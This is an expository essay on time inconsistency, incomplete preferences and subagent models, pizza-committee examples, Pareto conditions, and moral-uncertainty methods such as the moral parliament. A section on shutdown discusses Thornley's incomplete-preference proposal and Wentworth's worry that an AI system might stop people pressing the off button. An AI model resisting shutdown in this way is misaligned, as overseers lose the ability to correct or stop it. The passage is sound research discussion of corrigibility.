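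Brain scans have not clearly confirmed the division into planner and doer. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that some reward areas responded more strongly when one of two payments was immediate, which fits the idea of a doer. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in largely the same areas also tracked how much people valued delayed payments, which suggests that the brain makes a single valuation rather than two separate ones.

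Thomas Schelling was more interested in the tactics people use against themselves. As a boy he saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket fewer. He woke up cold each night and swore to put the blanket back, but by the next bedtime he was warm again and left it off. He always chose his blankets while warm, so the preference he had when cold never took effect. Schelling's account predicts that people will accept restrictions whose only benefit is to constrain their later selves.

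Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They offered customers an account that paid no more interest than an ordinary one but blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or savings target they had chosen. About 28 per cent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by about 80 per cent more among those offered the account than in a control group. This is good evidence that some people want to bind themselves, but most customers declined, perhaps because they were naive, had no such conflict or might need the money.

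Collective decisions about consumption alone may not give people the commitment they hope for from the state. *Collective Self-Control* (2017) finds that such decisions provide none in a model where voters' only problem is time inconsistency.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought people could control themselves without outside constraints, through a kind of bargaining between their successive selves. Each self would like to give in today and have all the later selves hold out. If Lena believes that giving in today makes her likely to give in next time, she has to compare whole series of choices. Suppose the choice between the two holidays comes up every year for five years, and she uses the averaged discount factors.

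| | Always take the short holiday | Always wait |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Five choices decided together | 30.2 | 30.3 |

She gives in if she considers only the first choice, but narrowly prefers to wait if she treats all five as a single choice. Grouping the choices wouldn't change her preference if she had a constant discount factor, because adding more choices would scale both totals by the same factor. Ainslie's account predicts that people will be more patient when they choose for a whole series at once, and that they will favour clear rules, such as never drinking, over vague ones that always allow an exception.

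Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the first prediction with students who chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The students were more patient when one decision covered a series of five choices. They were also somewhat more patient when the experimenters merely suggested that today's choice might indicate what they would choose later. Only the second, smaller effect directly supports Ainslie's claim, because outside the laboratory nothing forces Lena's later choices to match today's.

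The evidence for these models is compatible with Jackson and Yariv's explanation, and several of them may apply to the same person. A present-biased choice does not show which one applies, particularly since theories with enough selves can fit almost any behaviour.

### Values that change over a life

Lena's aims stay the same and her motives conflict only over timing, but people's aims can change over a lifetime. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

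Pettigrew treats the selves at different times as a group and asks which of their attitudes to combine. Arrow's theorem is an obstacle to combining their preference orderings, so he takes a weighted average of their utilities instead, and uses the person's present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is. Suppose Aneri's present self rates conservation at 7 and police work at 3. If she joins the police, her later self will rate police work at 8 and conservation at 4. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are.

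| Weight on her present self | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 |

She should join the police only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight. This threshold depends on putting her selves' utilities on the same scale. Pettigrew considers the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism, but that would hide any change in how much she cares about her career as a whole. He ends with a method that matches intervals by finding a gain to one self that is as large as a gain to another, even if the gains involve different outcomes.

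Matching the sizes of gains is enough when the same selves exist whatever Aneri chooses. But her choice determines which later self will exist, so she also has to compare levels of utility. For example, adding 4 to both of the officer's ratings changes neither the officer's preferences nor the sizes of the gains, but with equal weights police work now scores 7.5 and wins.

Another question is whether preferences a person no longer has should count. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about particle physics, and on the same day she receives offers from a band and a university. Pettigrew argues that past preferences can matter, although it seems odd to let an ambition she no longer has decide her career. On this view, people who benefit from others' sacrifices can owe some weight to what those others wanted, and the same can hold between past and present selves. If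 the young Blandine had gone without things to save money for a musical career, the present one would have some reason to consider her wishes before spending it on physics. Pettigrew also discusses the worry, under the name of moral blackmail, that an earlier self could then bind later ones by making sacrifices they never asked for.

To weigh future selves, Pettigrew draws on Derek Parfit's idea that we may care less about a later self the less closely it is connected with us psychologically. Giving later selves less weight in this way can make someone reverse her plans, which would let others exploit her. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational. His reply is more convincing for Aneri, whose values change, than for Lena, who loses the holiday she planned although she still wants the same things.

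### Which self is the true one?

Economists usually side with the planning self, but they side with the later self when they think a change of circumstances, such as hunger or cold weather, has caused the change of mind. The economists Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl object to this. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack a week in advance and were unexpectedly allowed to choose again when it arrived. Suppose a worker who has just eaten orders an apple, but a week later he is hungry and wants chocolate. If we attribute the change to the snack being close at hand, the chocolate is a temptation and the apple was his true preference, whereas if we attribute it to his hunger, he wanted chocolate all along and failed to predict it.

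An outside observer usually can't tell the two causes apart, so Krügel and Uhl consider it arbitrary to take sides. They also doubt that poor prediction explains choices that people make again and again. Someone who orders a winter coat on every cold day and returns it on every mild one should eventually notice the pattern, even without understanding it. Such a person may know what his later self will want and disagree with it, as the young Schelling did at bedtime.

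Krügel and Uhl do not deny that people sometimes mispredict their preferences, and they present no new experiment to show how often people instead disagree with their later selves. But their criticism is a good reason not to assume that Lena's cautious preferences are her real ones. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. A binding commitment can help a saver resist temptation, but nothing suggests that the older Fernando will be weak-willed or confused, so in his case it would let his younger self overrule him.

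We could learn more by asking people, both when they are hungry and when they are full, which choice should stand. If the office worker says while hungry that he would still rather be held to the apple, his employer has a good reason to give it to him. If he says the apple should stand whenever he is full and the chocolate whenever he is hungry, his employer needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

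## The pizza committee: unanimity rules and incomplete preferences

When two people, or two selves within one person, disagree and nobody can say who should prevail, one option is to change things only when both agree. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth studies this rule with a committee that chooses pizza toppings. Suppose its members are Mara, who cares only about having pepperoni, and Nils, who cares only about having mushrooms. They swap one pizza for another only if both consent. Olga, eating alone, craves both toppings and makes a swap only if it leaves neither craving less satisfied.

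| Pizza | Mara, or Olga's craving for pepperoni | Nils, or Olga's craving for mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

If the committee has a plain pizza, it will trade it for any of the others. Mara refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom because her utility would fall from 1 to 0, and Nils refuses the reverse trade for the same reason. The committee therefore trades a single-topping pizza only for one with both toppings.

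This rule has no dictator, and nobody has to compare Mara's gains with Nils's. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Unlike majority voting, it can't produce a cycle. No swap makes anyone worse off, so if a series of swaps ended with the original pizza, nobody could have gained at any step.

The drawback is that the result depends on which topping the committee starts with. If the shop always sends pepperoni, Mara always gets her way. That may be fair if she paid for the pizza, but not if the shop picked the topping at random. In Olga's case, ownership can't justify the result, because her craving for pepperoni can't own the pizza, so she would just be keeping whatever topping she happened to get.

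### A missing preference is not a tie

The committee's preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent between the two toppings. An indifferent person would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again if the swaps were free, and any small improvement to one topping would make them prefer it.

Suppose the shop also sells a double pepperoni pizza, worth 2 to Mara and 0 to Nils. If the committee were indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, it would have to prefer double pepperoni to mushroom, since it prefers double pepperoni to single. But it doesn't, because Nils still refuses to give up his mushrooms. So a utility function can't describe the committee's preferences by treating unranked pizzas as ties. Mushroom would need the same number as both pepperoni and double pepperoni, yet double pepperoni needs a higher number than pepperoni.

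The difference is harder to see with only the original four pizzas. The numbers 0, 1, 1 and 2 would correctly describe the committee's swaps, provided the committee keeps the pizza it has when two numbers are equal.

Wentworth also considers a "weak" utility function, which only has to match the committee's preferences for pairs it ranks. It could give plain cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, or it could swap the values for pepperoni and mushroom. Either version suggests a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that the committee doesn't have. A single choice by Olga could also suggest a preference she doesn't have, because she has to eat something even if she would say in a survey that she couldn't decide.

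### How many members a committee needs

Wentworth's general claim is that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. (If someone prefers B to A and C to B, he counts this as preferring C to A.)

To see why, we can list every complete ranking that respects a person's preferences and appoint one committee member for each. If she prefers B to A, every member agrees. If she has no preference between them, some members rank A above B and others rank B above A, so they block a swap in either direction. A finite number of options has a finite number of rankings, so the committee is finite.

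This committee is usually much larger than necessary. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. For the four pizzas, it is two. If there are three toppings, and Olga always welcomes an extra one but won't accept a trade that loses her a topping she already has, it is three. With infinitely many options, it can be infinite.

However, the order dimension need not match the number of motives a person has. Suppose Olga can't compare any two of ten desserts. Two committee members are enough to represent this, one with any ranking of the desserts and the other with the same ranking reversed. She may have ten reasons for her hesitation, or just one, such as never having tasted any of the desserts.

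Wentworth suggests that the result gives a theoretical basis for thinking that people contain many subagents, each with its own wants, which negotiate over what to do. He would bet that a full brain scan would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one. The theorem shows only that a committee could produce the same choices as Olga, so it doesn't support that bet. As with the models of multiple selves that can fit any behaviour, we would need other evidence to show that she contains one.

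### Sets of utility functions

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended expected utility theory to incomplete preferences. They dropped the assumption that a person can compare every pair of lotteries and represented her preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. She judges one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, she reserves judgement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) uses the same model.

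Suppose Olga's set contains the two columns of the first table and every weighted average of them. One coin toss gives her both toppings on heads and plain cheese on tails. Another gives her pepperoni on heads and mushroom on tails. Every function in the set assigns both tosses an expected utility of 0.5, so she is indifferent between them. But she can't rank either toss against a guaranteed pepperoni pizza, which is worth 1 according to one column and 0 according to the other.

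A smaller set of functions leaves fewer pairs of options unranked. Suppose Olga is sure that pepperoni deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. A pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza then each score between 0.4 and 0.6, but one score falls as the other rises, so she still can't rank them. A pizza with half the usual pepperoni scores at most 0.3, while mushroom scores at least 0.4, so she prefers the mushroom pizza to that one. If each craving had a full veto, she couldn't rank those two pizzas either.

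The model assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty a committee whose members have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities could represent a person's choices, but left the question open. *The shape of incomplete preferences*, by Nau, gives a related result for preferences at a single time. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities represents the preferences, but in most of them the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. For example, pepperoni might be worth more to Olga if it rains. At least one member of the set must combine probabilities with utilities that don't depend on circumstances, but ensuring that all of them do requires a stronger axiom.

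### When history matters

Wentworth interprets a missing preference as "keep what you have" mainly because this helps explain preferences that depend on the past. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as different situations. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so he never has to choose between them, and a committee can represent his preferences over these more detailed situations.

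Financial markets work in a similar way. Suppose Petra always keeps 20 per cent of her wealth in shares and Quentin 80 per cent, at today's prices. If each has 100 euros, together they hold half their wealth in shares. If Petra has 50 and Quentin 150, they hold 10 + 120 = 130 out of 200, or 65 per cent. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, but total demand for shares differs because earlier gains and losses have changed how wealth is divided between them. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole market.

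The two investors would never agree simply to move wealth from one to the other, since one of them would lose. The distribution of wealth is therefore like the single topping on the committee's pizza. But unlike the committee members, the investors can trade in a market, so if an outside offer would benefit Quentin and harm Petra, he may be able to pay her enough to accept it.

### A contract to give up vetoes

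In 2019 Wentworth thought that incomplete preferences need not lead to any loss. He changed his mind after another AI researcher, Nate Soares, pointed out that the members of a committee can make contracts as well as swaps. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with two people, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
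|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they both gave up these vetoes, they would end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Whether David gains from this depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

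| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability ¼ | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

David would reject the second arrangement because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. To avoid this, the third arrangement has them draw lots when they sign the contract, with a one-in-four chance that David must give up his veto. The figures in that row are averages over the draw. On average, the two have anchovy as often as before, and they have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings, which both prefer.

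Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever preferences are "strongly" incomplete, meaning that the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If there is no such trio, we can treat the unranked pairs as ties and describe the preferences with a single utility function. They conclude that a committee will keep making contracts until it behaves like a single utility maximiser. Mara and Nils have no reason to sign anything while there are only four pizzas, but adding double pepperoni makes their preferences strongly incomplete.

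### Loss from short-sightedness

The dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If a system has no preference between an early and a late shutdown, and small improvements to either don't change this, it should have no reason to spend resources influencing when someone presses the off button. But if the system had an incentive to complete its preferences, it might come to prefer one shutdown time and so gain a reason to interfere.

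Thornley replied that the losses come from a short-sighted veto rule, not from incomplete preferences. Under his proposed rule, an agent should reject a series of swaps if another available series ends with something at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest.

Suppose a single agent has both David's and John's utility functions and starts with mushroom. It knows that if it accepts anchovy, it will then be offered pepperoni, so it can end up with any of the three. Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom on both functions, so the agent must accept the anchovy. After that it may keep the anchovy or switch to pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them. An agent that can't foresee the second offer will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed, so Thornley doubted that this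 would give it a reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth objected that an agent thinking ahead may not know which offers it will get. Thornley answered that it can compare lotteries instead. Suppose the chance of a later pepperoni offer is p, and the agent plans to accept it. Taking the anchovy is then worth 3 − p by David's function and 1 + 2p by John's, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 and 2. Taking the anchovy is always worth more by David's function, and it is also worth more by John's if p is above ½, so in that case the agent should take it. If p is below ½, the two functions rank the options differently, so keeping the mushroom is not a mistake.

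The same kind of planning can replace the contract. If the agent plans for all 100 evenings at once and can draw lots, it will see that always refusing to swap is worse by both functions than the third arrangement in the table, and it can adopt that arrangement as its plan. As Thornley pointed out, an agent with incomplete preferences never has to act against a preference to follow such a plan, because it uses the plan only to choose between options it couldn't rank.

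This is easier for one person than for two. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so on the evening he has to give it up, he would gain by breaking his promise, and John needs some way to hold him to it. Someone who is simply unsure which pizza is better can follow her plan without enforcement. But if her craving for anchovy can take over when the box is open, her position is closer to David's.

### A rule that avoids exploitation

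Sami Petersen proved formal versions of this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The theorems cover two ways incomplete preferences might harm an agent. The veto rule can make it miss a gain, as David and John did. An agent that swaps freely between unranked options avoids this, but it might trade mushroom for pepperoni and then pepperoni for a mushroom pizza with a slice missing. Each of these swaps is permissible on its own, but together they leave the agent worse off.

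Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. This excludes the pizza with the missing slice, because the agent could have kept the whole one. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and has no cycles in its preferences never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain. With the right method of planning, this also holds under uncertainty.

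An agent that must remember its past options may gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

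If the agent meets options it had never considered, some gaps can close. Petersen limits how many by sorting the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. If there are no chance events, at least one option from each class remains open to arbitrary choice. For example, an agent that can compare accounting jobs with each other and music jobs with each other, but not accounting with music, will never have to rank the best accounting job against the best music job. This guarantee doesn't cover the pizza committee, whose pizzas can't be sorted this way because it can compare plain cheese with each single topping but not the two toppings with each other.

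In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule moves the whole problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He worried that an AI system that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off button would then stop people from pressing it. Petersen's theorems don't settle this, because they concern which plans are permissible at the start, and Wentworth's worry is about what the system does afterwards.

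### What decides the dispute

Incomplete preferences do not by themselves force an agent to accept avoidable losses, so Wentworth and Lorell go too far in their strongest conclusion, that avoiding such losses implies maximising a utility function. Their argument works best when a designer who thinks ahead builds an agent that doesn't, or when several people hold vetoes and can make binding contracts. They acknowledge that it is odd for David and John to plan ahead when signing the contract but not when choosing a pizza, although evolution or a training process could produce such agents.

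When applied to groups of people, their argument also requires shared beliefs. If David expects mushroom on only 10 evenings in 100 while John expects it on 50, no version of the contract will suit both. If John gives up his veto for certain, David will accept at most a 22 per cent chance of losing his own, but John will demand that this chance be at least 50 per cent.

Even if David and John agree about the offers, they still have to divide the gains. In the example with 20 and 80 evenings, any probability between ⅛ and ½ leaves both better off, but David wants a low one and John a high one. Each knows his own tastes best, so David can exaggerate his love of anchovy to get a better deal, and John may refuse to sign because he suspects this. Wentworth and Lorell allow for a breakdown in bargaining, but their argument assumes that both men's utilities are known.

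Drafting and enforcing a contract takes effort too. The third arrangement gives each man only 0.2 units more per evening, so it isn't worth signing if the effort outweighs that gain for either of them. Wentworth and Lorell, however, argue that if markets really have no representative agent, someone could make money from potential gains like these by arranging the missing contracts. That is a fair challenge to economists, but the contracts may be missing because they would cost more than they are worth.

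A person knows her own motives better than David and John know each other's, and she doesn't have to pay lawyers to settle a conflict between them. But she may find it hard to keep a promise to herself, as the savers who locked up their money evidently expected.

### When everyone is undecided

The committee is undecided even though Mara and Nils each know what they want. A planner may also have to decide for people who are undecided themselves. In 2015 Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon studied this case by giving each person and the planner a set of utility functions. They imposed a form of the Pareto condition: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner.

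Kurata and Nakamura explain that each of the planner's utility functions must therefore be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. This extends Harsanyi's theorem to undecided people. But the planner may ignore most of the possible combinations. Suppose Mara and Nils now both think, like Olga, that pepperoni deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. A planner who settles on exactly 60 per cent satisfies the condition. She will confidently order pepperoni rather than mushroom, although neither Mara nor Nils thinks it is better.

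Kurata and Nakamura add a condition, which they call Pareto*, that the planner can't judge one lottery to be at least as good as another unless somebody in the group does. For example, some people may prefer policy A to policy B while the rest can't compare them. The ordinary Pareto condition requires nothing here, because the group doesn't unanimously favour A. But nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, so Pareto* requires the planner either to prefer A or to reserve judgement.

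Their main theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, and at least one pair of outcomes that every utility function of every person ranks in the same strict order. The planner then satisfies Pareto* if and only if, for every way of picking one utility function from each person's set, her own set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. (The weights can't be negative or all zero, and she may add a constant.) The two conditions are mirror images:

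| Condition | What it requires of the planner's set |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Every function in it comes from some combination of individual functions. |
| Pareto* | Every combination of individual functions contributes some function to it. |

One direction of the proof is short. If nobody judges the first lottery to be at least as good as the second, each person has some utility function that ranks the second strictly higher. The planner's set contains a weighted sum of these functions that also ranks the second higher, so she can't judge the first to be at least as good.

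So if everyone's set contains the same utility function, apart from its scale, the planner's set must contain it too. If everyone has the same set and the planner satisfies both conditions, her set must match theirs. She would then have to leave pepperoni and mushroom unranked, as Mara and Nils do.

The conditions don't fix the weights, so a planner who copies Mara's set satisfies both conditions, whatever Nils thinks. They also apply only when the probabilities are known. In a companion paper, Kurata and Nakamura found that Pareto* has the problem of the two duellists when people hold different beliefs, so they use a weaker condition there. Finally, a planner who correctly reserves judgement between two pizzas must still order one, and the conditions don't determine which.

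Pareto* is attractive for planners because it stops them from passing off their own opinion as the group's. It is less convincing as a rule for combining Olga's motives, because if none of them settles how much pepperoni matters, she may still think it over and decide. She would then claim more certainty than any of her motives provides, but she would be resolving her own doubts rather than other people's.

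## A person divided between moral theories: parliaments and coalitions of subagents

People who can't decide which moral theory is true still have to act, much as the planner who reserved judgement between two pizzas still had to order one.

Rosa has 10,000 euros to give to a children's clinic, an animal sanctuary, or a project that grows cheap beans, which would feed poor families and replace some meat. Her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 in theory A, which holds that only human welfare matters, and 0.4 in theory B, which holds that animals matter as much as people.

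| | Clinic (X) | Beans (Y) | Sanctuary (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A, credence 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory B, credence 0.4 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Philosophers call such scores choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The same table applies to a foundation with ten trustees, six sure of A and four sure of B. The main methods for combining the theories lead to different choices.

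| Method | Clinic | Beans | Sanctuary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory: A's scores alone | 10 | 9 | 0 | clinic |
| Favourite option: chance of being the best | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | clinic |
| Borda count, weighted by credence | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | clinic |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6 | 9 | 4 | beans |
| Random ballot: chance of winning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | clinic or sanctuary |

### Acting on one theory

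The simplest method is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. But the result depends on how Rosa counts theories. Suppose she splits A into two versions that disagree about promises but agree about charity, and gives each a credence of 0.3. B is then the theory she finds most likely, so she must give to the sanctuary, although she still thinks the clinic is probably the best choice. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who gives utilitarianism 90 per cent, split evenly between ten versions, and egoism 10 per cent. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so that person would have to act as an egoist.

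Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two versions of a theory as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the versions disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that hardly any versions pass this test. They imagine a woman who is almost certain that benefits to the worse-off count for more, but doesn't know exactly how much more. Each precise version of her view gets about 1 per cent of her credence, while utilitarianism gets 2 per cent. If these versions count separately, she would have to act as a utilitarian despite being 98 per cent sure that utilitarianism is wrong.

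Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem, because the credences of all versions that favour the clinic add up. But since each theory prefers something else to the beans, the beans get no support, even though both theories score them just one point below the best option.

### Weighing the theories

MacAskill and colleagues would have Rosa multiply each theory's scores by her credence in it and add the results, as expected utility theory does with probabilities. The beans then get 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.

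One argument for treating moral doubt like doubt about facts uses the example of Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding what to eat.

This method needs a common unit for the theories, just as a sum of utilities needs one for people. If B's scores were 100 times as large, the sanctuary would win. Even a theory that Rosa hardly believes could determine the choice. If her credence in B were only 0.01 but its scores were 1,000 times as large, the clinic would get 9.9, the beans about 98.9 and the sanctuary 100. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident,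 is as bad as killing a human being.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should also be uncertain how the theories' scales compare. In their example, Doug could save a life by lying. He mostly believes utilitarianism but has a credence of 1 per cent in a theory that forbids lying no matter how many lives it would save. If a life has the same value in both theories, the ban on lying overrides everything a utilitarian cares about. But if a lie is equally bad in both, saving a life has the same overriding importance for a utilitarian. In this second comparison, they count the lie as 99 units better than honesty for a utilitarian and 1 unit worse for the other theory. Doug should therefore lie if his credence in the second comparison is at least a 99th of his credence in the ban.

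This gives the answer most people would want. But it does so by making utilitarianism as fanatical as its rival, so Doug's decision still depends on very small credences.

### Theories as voters

Some moral theories rank options without scoring them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that for Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories they recommend voting, with each theory given votes in proportion to the person's credence in it.

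Their main example is Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and people will die. A retrial would also end in acquittal, but later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Theory | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict | retrial | acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial | acquit | convict |
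| Duty-based theory | 0.31 | acquit | retrial | convict |

If Julia follows her favourite theory or chooses the option most likely to be right, she will convict an innocent man. The Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it, scores the retrial at 1.34, acquittal at 0.96 and conviction at 0.70. Putting the retrial first seems right, because every theory ranks it first or second.

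Majority voting between pairs also favours the retrial. However, when majorities form a cycle, every method based on them can respond to increased credence in a theory by choosing an option that the theory ranks lower. The Borda count never does this. MacAskill and colleagues describe a military commander who has four plans and credence in five theories. One majority-based method chooses the plan whose worst defeat by another plan is smallest, which is at first plan D. An argument then raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and the method switches to plan B, even though that theory ranks D above B.

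But the Borda count sends Rosa's money to the clinic, because it ignores how close the beans come to being the best option on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with almost the same numbers, and recommend the Borda count only when theories don't provide such scores.

Its result also depends on how finely Rosa divides her options. If she lists two bean projects, one slightly worse than the other, the better one gets 2.0 points and the clinic gets 1.8. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by putting a measure on the set of options, so that near-copies need not count twice. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the count implicitly turns rankings into scores. He proposes a rule based on pairwise defeats, which he thinks mostly avoids the commander's problem.

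### Giving theories an equal say

Other theories provide scores but no way to compare them with another theory's. Utilitarians and prioritarians, for instance, agree that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this doesn't give them a common unit. Suppose prioritarian value is the square root of the years a person lives, and a drug would give two patients nine more years each. If both are 16, saving the second patient adds 9 units of utilitarian value and √25 − √16 = 1 unit of prioritarian value. If both are 64, it still adds 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian ones. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and nearly 17 in the second.

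The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every moral theory the same range of value between its worst and best options, as relative utilitarianism does for people. Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the average option and the best.

MacAskill and colleagues instead equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. To do this, Rosa subtracts each theory's mean from its scores and divides the results by the theory's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A has a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50, so its scores become 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41. B's are the same in reverse order. Weighting the scores by credence gives the beans 0.59, the clinic −0.07 and the sanctuary −0.52. Multiplying B's original scores by 100 would no longer change these results.

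MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is the best way to give every theory an "equal say". They use total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism to show how badly a careless comparison can go. Suppose we scale the two theories so that a gain to one person counts equally under both in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the same gain raises the total just as much but hardly changes the average, so total utilitarianism would decide almost every question about population. If we instead matched the theories in a world far more crowded than ours, average utilitarianism would decide those questions.

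Trustees can demand an equal say because it is unfair to ignore them, but MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory can't be treated unfairly. They argue instead that when there is no fact about how two theories compare, giving one of them more influence than Rosa's credence warrants would bias her decision for no reason.

She must also decide which options to include when she calculates the variance. Suppose she includes only those available to her, and the sanctuary closes. With two options left, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on both theories, so the clinic wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The beans won while the sanctuary was open, so losing an option she wouldn't have chosen has changed her choice. She could avoid this by including every option she might ever face, but she can hardly list them all.

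### A parliament in one mind

Newberry and Ord avoid a common scale. They develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 suggestion that we imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and act on the parliament's decisions. In their preferred version, the delegates first bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. Without the bargaining, this is a random ballot, in which one vote drawn at random decides the outcome.

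Rosa's parliament has 60 delegates for A and 40 for B. If they all vote for their favourites, A's delegates can expect a score of 6 and B's a score of 4. If they all vote for the beans, both sides get 9. Under majority rule, A's delegates could ignore B's, but here even a small party has something to trade, because each of its votes has some chance of winning.

But the deal is fragile. Each cell in this table shows the expected score for A's delegates first and for B's second.

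| | B's delegates vote for the sanctuary | B's delegates vote for the beans |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegates vote for the clinic | 6, 4 | 9.6, 3.6 |
| A's delegates vote for the beans | 5.4, 9.4 | 9, 9 |

Each side does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hugo and Ivan faced. Trustees could avoid this dilemma by signing a contract, and Rosa can avoid it by imagining delegates who keep their word.

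A real lottery could pick an option with hardly any support, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, but then the option with the most votes wins. If A's delegates knew this, they would refuse to bargain, because their 60 votes would be enough to choose the clinic. Real politicians would soon see through the deception, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can imagine delegates who don't. The parliament therefore helps Rosa look for compromises, but it doesn't show that people in the delegates' position would accept them.

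The parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory doesn't get more delegates by treating every choice as momentous. It also makes no difference whether the delegates for ten versions of utilitarianism form one party or ten, as long as they want the same thing.

The parliament can favour compromise more than expected choiceworthiness does. Suppose the beans scored 6.5 on A and 5 on B. Their expected choiceworthiness would be 5.9, slightly less than the clinic's 6. But the delegates would compare the beans with a lottery worth 6 on A and 4 on B, so both sides would prefer the beans.

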